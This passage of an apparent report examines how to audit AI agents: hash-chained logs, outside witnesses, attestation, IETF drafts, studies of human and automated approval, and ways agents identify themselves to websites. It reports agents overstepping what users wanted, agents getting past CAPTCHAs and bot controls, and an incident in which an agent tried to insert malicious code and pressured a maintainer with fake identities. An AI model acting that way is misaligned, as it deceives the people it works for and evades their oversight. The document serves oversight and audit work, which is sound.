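The firm can still rewrite anything it recorded after it last lodged a code. If it lodges one each night, it has until that night to invent an approval for a payment made at 10:00. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or a second party who co-signs. Trusted timestamp services also help by receiving a hash and returning it with a signed time, which Sharif estimates takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. The gateway could therefore get a timestamp for every approval before it releases the payment. That would prevent the backdated approval, since nobody could get an outside timestamp for 11 March on 13 March.

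An outside copy of the log has to be held by another organisation. Sharif recommends keeping a second, append-only copy under separate control and suggests the firm's compliance team as one possible keeper, but a copy held there adds little protection if management is trying to deceive. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts its evidence on a blockchain instead. An audit firm or a timestamp service would work equally well for the manufacturer.

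Privacy law may require the firm to erase a record that contains personal data. Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that keeps its hash, so the inspector can still check the chain. The inspector should count these markers and ask about each one, since a dishonest firm could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing payment.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one entry in a simple chain, the inspector must work through every entry between it and the lodged code. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. With eight records, the program hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four codes, then two, then one. The last code is called the root, and the firm lodges it outside the firm.

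The firm can use an inclusion proof to show that record 3 is in the log. It supplies the record and three codes: the one for record 4, the joint code for records 1 and 2, and the joint code for records 5 to 8. The inspector hashes record 3, combines it with these codes in order and should get the root. A proof for a log of a million records would need 20 codes, and *Right to History* cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 KB. The manufacturer could use such a proof to show a supplier that finance had approved one order without revealing any other order.

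A consistency proof shows that the firm has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when the log had four records, and the firm now presents a root for eight, along with the joint code for records 5 to 8. The auditor combines the old root with that code, and the result will equal the new root only if nobody has changed the first four records. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, has used both kinds of proof at very large scale.

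A dishonest firm could still keep two logs and show the root of one to the inspector and the root of the other to its bank. Each log would pass every test by itself. Outside witnesses make this difficult. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root it signed. If the inspector and the bank both insist on signatures from two of the same three witnesses, at least one witness would have to sign both versions. Schrock adds that witnesses must have separate management and keys, so three servers run by one company count as one witness.

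### What a perfect log can leave out

None of this shows that the firm recorded every action. If the harness never records the €14,200 payment, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao reports that Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in agent logs for their *Hearsay* study. A hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

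A chain also doesn't ensure that its entries are true. It preserves a false approval just as well as a real one, and Sahu warns that anyone with the signing key can produce a valid log of events that never happened.

Sequence numbers can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) places separate recording programs at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and handovers to other agents. Each program numbers its entries. If the tool-call log jumps from 211 to 213, somebody has removed or lost entry 212. But a payment that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, and a firm that controls the counter can delete an entry and renumber the rest. The manufacturer could make its numbers harder to fake by printing them on purchase orders, because a supplier would still have order 212 if its entry were missing from the log.

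It is better still if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. In Racioppi's design, the systems behind the gateway accept only the gateway's own credential. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies the same principle to agents that manage servers with Kubernetes, a common system for running software. The agent's network has no path to the cluster's control interface, and separate tool servers hold the credentials. The control interface also enforces its own rules on agents, so restrictions still apply if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. For the manufacturer, this means the agent never holds the bank login and the bank applies its own limit.

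Neither design has results yet. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements. Racioppi plans to crash and restart the gateway and count the calls that reach the systems behind it without leaving a record, with a target of zero.

Racioppi is too optimistic in also arguing that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, because the operator hands out the credentials. A deceiving firm could give the agent a second bank login on 11 March and cancel it on 13 March, and the gateway's log would not show a payment made in between. The inspector should ask the bank for a dated list of every login on the account. Sending a payment request directly from the agent's server is also a useful live test, and the request should fail. To find payments missing from the log, the inspector has to reconcile it with the bank's records.

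### Proof of which software was running

The firm might also switch the gateway off for a day or run a version that approves everything. Remote attestation, which is hardware-backed proof of which software a machine is running, can help rule this out.

When the server starts, protected hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. The inspector's computer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number and the hash with its built-in key. The inspector checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the hash of a reviewed gateway version. The random number prevents the firm from replaying an old answer.

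An answer given in April doesn't show which version of the gateway was running in March. The firm could have an outsider send random numbers throughout the month and keep the replies. A neater solution is to make the log's signing key available only to the reviewed version of the gateway, so that any valid signature on a March record must have come from that version. *HANSARD* does part of this by keeping its recorders' keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator is not meant to be able to read.

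There are several limits on what attestation can establish:

- The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it works properly. Somebody has to review the code and confirm that the reviewed code produces that hash.
- The hash may not cover the settings. If the €10,000 limit is in a separate file, the firm could raise it to €1 million and the hash would stay the same.
- Only the attested machine is covered. An undeclared agent on a laptop at another plant is unaffected.
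- The firm usually has the hardware in its own building or rents it from a cloud provider, and the protection can fail. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors.
- Attestation doesn't involve the approver at all. Schrock treats it as complementary to a signed approval, since it vouches for the machine and the signature vouches for the use of a named person's key.

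Attestation is most useful for catching errors and carelessness, such as a gateway that nobody restarted after an update. A firm that intends to deceive can keep its attested gateway working correctly and send unapproved payments through another route.

### The IETF drafts

Several of the formats above are Internet-Drafts, which vendors may present as standards. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft. It expires after six months unless the author renews it, and its standard notice says it should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif's draft has "Standards Track" on its cover, but that only states the author's intention. The IETF's tracker listed the March version as an individual submission with no intended status.

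Two other individual drafts deal more with outside parties. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the company operating the agent signs each record, and an independent custodian keeps the log. This arrangement is the closest of all these designs to what the inspector needs. The April version was set to expire on 15 October 2026. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes an overall architecture for such audits. On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, according to the history of the proposal *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

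An IETF working group on the identity of software has adopted one draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Adoption means that the group has taken on the work, but it doesn't make the text a standard. The draft describes how agents can use existing identity standards, and its July version lists authors from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. Since September, the draft has continued under the name AI Identity Management System.

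| Draft | What it records | Who can vouch for the record | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Agent actions, decisions and handovers | The agent at low trust levels, preferably a separate gateway at higher ones; outside timestamps optional | Individual draft |
| Sahu | One signed receipt per action | The program that controls the agent; no outside party required | Individual draft |
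| Schrock | A person's approval of one exact action | The approver's own key, with an optional check by witnesses | Individual draft |
| Emirdag | Signed records of important agent actions | The operator, with an independent custodian for the log | Individual draft, April version expired |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Minimum audit fields, within a wider identity framework | Depends on the deployment | Adopted by a working group, not a standard |

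Sharif's draft converts each record to a standard form before hashing it, while Sahu's hashes the exact bytes of the previous line, so a checker written for one format will reject the other's chain. Sahu's method avoids disputes about formatting and also covers fields that the checker doesn't recognise. Sahu's receipt has no separate field for a human approval, so a firm would have to record it among the general details of the action.

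Even the adopted draft isn't enough for the manufacturer. It requires logs that reveal tampering, and Zhao notes that it doesn't count a click in a local interface as authorisation by itself. But the seven minimum audit fields include the requested action without arguments such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still not show whom the agent paid.

Schrock's draft includes a safeguard for cases in which the approval service controls the directory of keys, but states that the reference implementation does not yet apply it. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that it uses the reference software and still lack that protection.

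The manufacturer's contract with the vendor should therefore list the fields the manufacturer needs and require hashes to be stored outside both companies. If the contract refers to a draft, it should name the exact version. Sharif's August revision made it mandatory to state whether each record was written before or after the action, so a log that met the March version would fail the newer check.

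## Testing whether human approval is real

Suppose the manufacturer's log for March contains forty restricted payments, each preceded by a signed approval from the finance manager's phone. She may still not have evaluated any of them. She might have approved them out of habit because the earlier requests were all fine, approved a day's requests all at once before a meeting, or seen too little on the screen to notice a problem.

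*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

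A dispute over American health insurance shows what approval without judgement might look like at scale. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director at the insurer Cigna rejected 60,000 claims in a month. That would leave less than ten seconds per claim, even if the director did nothing else for 160 working hours. Courthouse News, citing the news organisation ProPublica, gives a figure of 1.2 seconds per claim. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna replied that the process is a standard review of common, low-cost treatments and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. The case was still open in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

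### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would make these decisions by default on most individual and team plans, and presented an experiment in support. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then allows or blocks each call. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

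For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the full result:

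| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat.

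Anthropic's production data support the same conclusion. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in an earlier article. The 97% proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The rejection rate for plans that Claude presents before starting a task is more informative, at 39%. Some of those users may want a different design, but they must have read the plan to know that.

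With 1,053 testers, chance is a minor concern, since the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have harmed them, and approving it may have seemed reasonable in a throwaway environment. A finance manager who has to answer for a missing €14,200 has more reason to look. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how many were qualified to judge the commands, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text and developers in its chart. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop to 5%, because people who click quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often.

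Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and clearly dangerous commands are a favourable test for its check. In its earlier article, the company reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it never examined edits to files inside the project. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary traffic, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's.

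The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a fair assessment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but points to the 11% that the check let through and asks for more independent confirmation. The study is strong evidence that frequent prompts can lead people to approve actions without judgement. It does not establish that 13.6% is people's normal refusal rate, or that the check would do equally well on payments.

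### What independent studies found

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, although they spent only about eight seconds on each prompt.

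Several differences could explain the gap with Anthropic's result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and supervising the agent was the participants' whole job. More than a third of the requests were improper, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command in a long run of routine ones, and real approvers usually work under conditions closer to theirs.

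Yan also asked some participants to set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and the share of improper activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 improper actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group, participants approved 133 when prompted. A firm can't assume that fewer prompts will make people examine the remaining ones more closely.

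Survey evidence suggests that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results are a reason not to accept security training as proof of careful approval. Only 20% said they logged or audited agent actions.

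For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the consequences of the action, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If a finance manager has approved fifty orders from one supplier, the software should not treat that as standing approval for the next fifty.

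Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the effect of reviewer fatigue. In one version, a simulated reviewer is reliable for the first 25 requests and then makes more and more mistakes. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions reduced that share to 42%. The simulation shows how a firm could become less safe by adding approvals, but its figures are unsuitable for setting a real limit because Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people.

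### Seeded tests

An inspector can measure refusals directly with seeded tests, which are harmless requests made to look dangerous and placed among real ones. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

For the manufacturer, a seeded request could be an order from a familiar supplier with a new bank account, a payment for an invoice the firm has already paid, or a part at ten times its usual price. The finance manager must be able to spot the problem from what she normally sees, and the firm's policy must clearly require her to refuse. Borderline requests make poor tests because there is no agreed answer. When Turan had three AI models play reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the models agreed only moderately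 on which of 125 actions were risky.

The gateway has to block every seeded payment, even if the manager approves it, and immediately cancel her approval because it carries a genuine signature. The inspector should also list the tests in advance and store a hash of the list outside the firm. Otherwise the firm could claim that a real improper payment was a test.

Suppose the firm's reviewers refuse 4 of 30 seeded requests, or 13.3%. With so few tests, their true refusal rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives a 95% range of

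(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. With p = 0.133 and n = 30, this becomes (0.197 ± 0.137) / 1.128, or roughly 5% to 30%. The inspector therefore can't tell whether these reviewers are better than a team that refuses 10%. But even at the top of the range, seven in ten such requests would get through, which is enough to conclude that the approval step doesn't work.

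Reviewers would have to refuse 29 out of 29 such requests to show with 95% confidence that they refuse at least 90% of them. If their true refusal rate were exactly 90%, they would refuse all 29 less than 5% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and reviewers are about equally careful. If five reviewers received six tests each, one of them might have made all four refusals while the others approved everything. The inspector should list the results by reviewer and by how many requests that person had already handled in the session. Tests given only at the start of a session would miss the decline that Anthropic found.

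Evaluators should also count how many ordinary requests the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on the seeded tests without judging anything. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused during the experiment.

Seeding works best where there are many approvals. Thirty tests among 12,000 requests would be hard to notice, but the manufacturer has only forty restricted payments a month. If the inspector put all thirty tests into March, 43% of that month's requests would be fake, and the finance manager would soon start watching for them. Spread over a year, the tests would make up about 6% of requests.

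### Time, workload and refusals

The approval log also provides three indicators that take less work to check: the time spent on each approval, the number of approvals per reviewer-hour, and the refusal rate for each type of action.

Suppose a larger firm records 12,000 approvals by five reviewers in an eight-hour day. Even with no breaks, each reviewer has an average of 12 seconds per approval. At that rate, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth prompt after ten minutes and spends nearly all of the shift beyond it, where Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of prompts.

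Reviewers who average twelve seconds per request may still be judging them. Yan's participants needed only eight seconds to block most of the improper actions, and some requests are simple. A better method is to time a careful review and work out how many the team could have done. If checking a payment against its invoice takes 90 seconds, five reviewers can check at most 1,600 in an eight-hour day. At least 10,400 of the 12,000 approvals therefore got less time than a proper check requires, however the reviewers divided their time.

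Refusal rates are most useful when the inspector breaks them down by type of request. Among Yan's participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. This suggests that people are distinguishing between requests. If the manufacturer's finance team refuses 1% of repeat orders and also 1% of orders from new suppliers, the inspector should ask why the extra risk makes no difference. The ICO's toolkit recommends logging when and why reviewers override the AI. The reasons should also show whether the reviewer rejected one action or the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to offer. Without it, the agent might try the same thing in a slightly different form.

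All of these tests can mislead an inspector, and a firm can game them:

| Test | How it can mislead | How a firm can game it | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | Reviewers may catch crude fakes but miss subtle problems | Warn the reviewers, or put its best people on duty | Choose the requests and dates, vary them, and tell as few people as possible |
| Time per approval | An open prompt counts as reading time even if the reviewer is at lunch | Delay each click automatically | Measure the gap between one reviewer's successive answers, and look for suspiciously regular ones |
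| Approvals per reviewer-hour | The average hides rushed periods | List reviewers who do no reviewing, or bundle many actions into one request | Compare names with duty rosters and signing keys, and count the actions inside each request |
| Refusal rate by type | A reliable agent may give reviewers little to refuse | Refuse some harmless requests, then approve them on the next attempt | Follow each refusal to see whether the request changed |

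These methods work best with firms that are honest or merely careless, because someone at the firm usually has to help place the seeded requests and supply the timing data. A firm that intends to deceive the inspector can warn its reviewers about them. The inspector can still interview the reviewers without their managers present and ask them to explain a few recent approvals using the original documents. None of these tests is available if the operator is abroad and refuses to cooperate.

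### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. In its study of agent use, quoted on the wiki jc-aiwiki, the company argues that this "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather focus on whether people are in a position to oversee the agent effectively. Elsewhere, Anthropic recommends letting users approve a whole plan in advance and intervene while the agent carries it out, because most want to exercise judgement over strategy rather than single steps.

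The experiments support part of this argument. People who spend the day approving harmless requests become worse at catching a dangerous one, and the firm also pays for their time. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to deploy agents by the thousand, which adds to the problem. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can run them with fewer interruptions. Someone who approves a plan also doesn't see the details that the agent settles later. If the finance manager approves a plan to "restock hydraulic parts", she hasn't seen the bank account that will receive €14,200.

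Others accept that current approvals often fail but want to repair them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents make effective oversight difficult and that long use of automation weakens the skills overseers need. They propose giving overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities, with software and working practices that support critical judgement. Developers also seem to want a say at important moments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

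Human review can also catch serious problems. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, but a human reviewer caught it. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, concludes that approvers need information from a source other than the agent. For the finance manager, that would mean seeing the supplier's bank details from the firm's own database beside those in the request.

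A person may also know things that are not recorded in any software, such as that the firm is in a legal dispute with the supplier. If the payment turns out to be wrong, that person can explain the decision and answer for it.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Anthropic objects to approving *every* action, and its August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The best-supported rule would therefore reserve human approval for a small number of consequential actions and require firms to test that approval. Reviewing forty payments a month at five minutes each takes the finance manager less than three and a half hours. If a firm needs 12,000 approvals a day, its rule probably covers too much, and it should narrow the rule, limit what the agent can do or hire many more reviewers.

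### Can an automated check count as approval?

If the rule requires a person's approval, an automated check does not satisfy it, even if the check is more accurate. The 89% result is a reason to consider changing the rule, but a firm that prefers the automated check still has to follow the current rule until it is changed.

UK data protection law takes a similar approach to significant decisions about people, such as rejecting a job applicant. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that designing or configuring a system does not by itself make someone involved in its later decisions. By the same reasoning, the employee who set up the payment check has not approved a payment that it lets through two months later.

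The regulator applies this test to clicks as well. In one of its examples, a recruiting manager focuses on candidates the software marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance on the same law, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), sets out the expectation that a trained person with the power to change the outcome will consider the relevant facts before each decision takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough. These rules don't cover payments to suppliers, but they would apply if the manufacturer used an agent to reject job applicants in the UK.

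A firm could argue that its finance manager gave standing approval by writing the instructions that the check applies. This argument works if the policy allows standing approval and the instructions set firm bounds, such as "listed suppliers, up to €10,000 in 30 days", but not if a model has to guess what the manager would have wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, its check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a piece of work, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

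An automated check can still refuse payments without breaking the rule, because the rule only restricts which payments may go ahead. The manufacturer could run the check first and send whatever passes to the finance manager. She would then see even fewer bad requests and might become less alert, so the firm should continue the seeded tests.

The log should record "automated check allowed" and the check's version, so that nobody counts the entry as a person's approval. The inspector should also ask when the firm's settings last changed. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans used the automated check unless someone had chosen a different default. A team could therefore have stopped giving human approval that week without anyone at the firm deciding to.

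## Identifying agents to outside parties

When the purchasing agent places order 5127 on 12 March, the supplier's web shop makes its own record of the order, which the manufacturer cannot edit. If that record also showed that an agent placed the order, the inspector could reconcile the shop's list of agent orders with the manufacturer's action log. Agent identifiers are meant to make this possible, but their value as evidence depends on what information they contain and who vouches for it.

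| Claim | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is present | "An agent sent this request" | Which agent, and who answers for it |
| Which agent | The purchasing agent, version 3.2 | Who runs it |
| Who runs it | The manufacturer, or a company that hosts the agent | Whose task it is carrying out |
| On whose behalf | A buyer at the main plant | What the buyer allowed |
| With what authority | Orders of up to €20,000 each until June | Whether anyone consented to this order |

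Even all five claims together don't prove that a person approved order 5127. The claim about authority comes closest, but it usually describes a standing approval. The manufacturer's rule requires the finance manager's consent to this €14,200 order, and an agent with genuine credentials can place the order without it. The firm could attach a hash of her signed approval to the order, but the evidence would then be the approval rather than the agent's identifier.

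Chan and colleagues note that no methods exist for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, so an order from a sub-agent may not carry the purchasing agent's identifier.

### A name in the header

Browsers normally send a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the software, with each request. An agent's developer can put the agent's name there. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, Google did this on 20 March 2026 for agents that browse on users' behalf from Google's infrastructure.

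Nobody issues or revokes the name an agent sends to a website, and any program can send any text as its name. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that the open-source tool Crawl4AI reported an older browser version than the one it was using. A shop can check the name by seeing whether the request came from an internet address that the developer has published, but this works only if the agent runs in the developer's data centre and not on a buyer's laptop. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an Internet-Draft, calls the current mix of names and address lists inconsistent.

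### Signed web requests

HTTP Message Signatures, a web standard published in February 2024, lets the sender of a request sign it. Web Bot Auth applies the standard to bots and agents. Willison has described how it works for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and WorkOS, a software vendor, explains the individual fields:

1. OpenAI publishes a public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
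2. When the agent requests a page, OpenAI's infrastructure adds a header that names chatgpt.com as the signer.
3. It signs parts of the request together with the time, an expiry time, a one-time number and a reference to the key.
4. The web shop fetches the public key and checks the signature and expiry.

The expiry time limits how long someone who copies a signed request has to send it again. The request in WorkOS's example stays valid for an hour, and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other firms' websites, recommends short validity periods.

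OpenAI can revoke a key by removing it from the published directory. Cloudflare checks the signatures for the websites it serves. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that an end user directs, whose infrastructure signs its requests, and that complies with Cloudflare's policy. An agent could stop meeting these conditions and lose the status while its key is still valid.

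A valid signature shows whose infrastructure sent the request. ChatGPT agent's signature identifies OpenAI to the shop, but not the customer who gave the instruction. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, add that a signature doesn't show that an AI model took part, since an ordinary script can use the same credentials. They propose asking the client a reading-comprehension question. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. This test could help a shop keep scripts out of a service meant for agents, but it would not expose an agent posing as a person, because people can answer the questions too.

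### Delegation tokens

A delegation token links an agent to a user's account. Most systems use a standard called OAuth. The buyer logs in to the web shop and agrees that the agent may place orders. The shop's authorisation server then issues a token listing the agent's permissions, and the agent sends it with each order. The shop checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action. The buyer or the shop can revoke the token, and the agent never needs the buyer's password. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues builds on OAuth and related standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

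Kadaboina (2026) objects in *Anumati* that OAuth permissions determine whether an agent may do something but not under what conditions. For example, they can't require the agent to notify its user before an action above a certain cost, a rule close to the manufacturer's. This is true of ordinary OAuth permissions, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to one payment of a set amount to a named payee. If the authorisation server issued such a token only after the finance manager consented, the token would be good evidence that the manager approved that payment. Most tokens instead record a single decision made weeks or months earlier, perhaps without much thought. Kadaboina built a system that asked people to accept new terms of service, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

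Kadaboina proposes that the agent record, before each action, which clause of the service's policy it considered and why it decided to proceed. The paper calls this "proof of adherence", which is too strong a term because the agent supplies the reasoning itself.

### Registries and certified credentials

A registry is a list of agents kept by a body other than their operators, and that body may also certify facts about the agents. China's *Implementation Opinions* of May 2026 propose to "explore" registration platforms for agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, the platforms would manage agents' digital identities, publish declarations of what each agent can do, and let users search for agents. They would also support enquiries about an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

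The document leaves open who would issue the identities, who could revoke them and whether registration would be compulsory. Other countries would also have to decide whether to recognise the identities. A certificate that an agent can pause for approval would not show that it paused on a particular occasion, and neither would a screenshot of its settings.

The United States has no equivalent platform even for its own government. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

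| Mechanism | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can revoke it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the header | The agent's developer | The service provider, sometimes against published addresses | Nobody | Little, unless the address also matches |
| Signed request | The company whose infrastructure runs the agent | The service provider, or a company such as Cloudflare | The company that holds the key | Whose infrastructure sent the request |
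| Delegation token | An authorisation server, after a user consents | The service provider | The user or the authorisation server | Which account delegated which permissions |
| Registry credential | The registry or a certifier | Anyone with access to the registry | The registry or certifier | Registered facts about the agent and its developer |

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only seven published a stable name and address range that websites could check, and only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Six used browser names and internet addresses that made them look like ordinary Chrome users. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did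 not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their developers have not documented.

Signatures have become more common since then. *Fingerprint Launches Signed AI Agent Ecosystem To Identify Authorized Agentic AI* (2026), a February press release in Financial IT, lists OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser as signed agents. Search Engine Journal reports that Google is adopting cryptographic identity too. Fingerprint, which sells fraud-prevention software, promises to detect authorised agents with "100% certainty", but that promise doesn't cover agents that never sign.

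Standards work is still at an early stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, and the consultancy IDMWORKS lists research on agent authentication and identity as one of the initiative's three pillars. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference session on 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, but still describes NIST's project to demonstrate the identification and authorisation of agents as "planned". Many other bodies are also working on AI standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between W3C and IETF, which set many of the technical standards for the web and the internet.

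### Agents behind a person's login

An agent can work without any of these mechanisms, which is their main weakness. Suppose the buyer at the second plant runs an agent in an ordinary browser that is already logged in to the web shop. The shop sees the buyer's account, the plant's internet address and a normal version of Chrome. If the inspector later finds an unapproved order for €14,200, the firm can claim that the buyer placed it by hand and that the limit on the agent therefore never applied.

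This doesn't require intent to deceive. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, runs in the user's browser and can inherit its cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. In early 2026 Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to websites with nine defences, including CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep programs out. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, got past all nine when they used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

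Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Six completed their tasks, and the controls fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so Wang and colleagues think the controls probably blocked it because it had identified itself. The result shows how a website can end up penalising honest agents, though it doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

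### Telling agents from people by behaviour

If an agent has no identifier, a website can still look for differences in how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. Wang and colleagues compared the seven agents with 56 students on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, several agents pasted text instead of typing it, and the students typed more slowly and less regularly. A classifier that used only behaviour scored 0.9994 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

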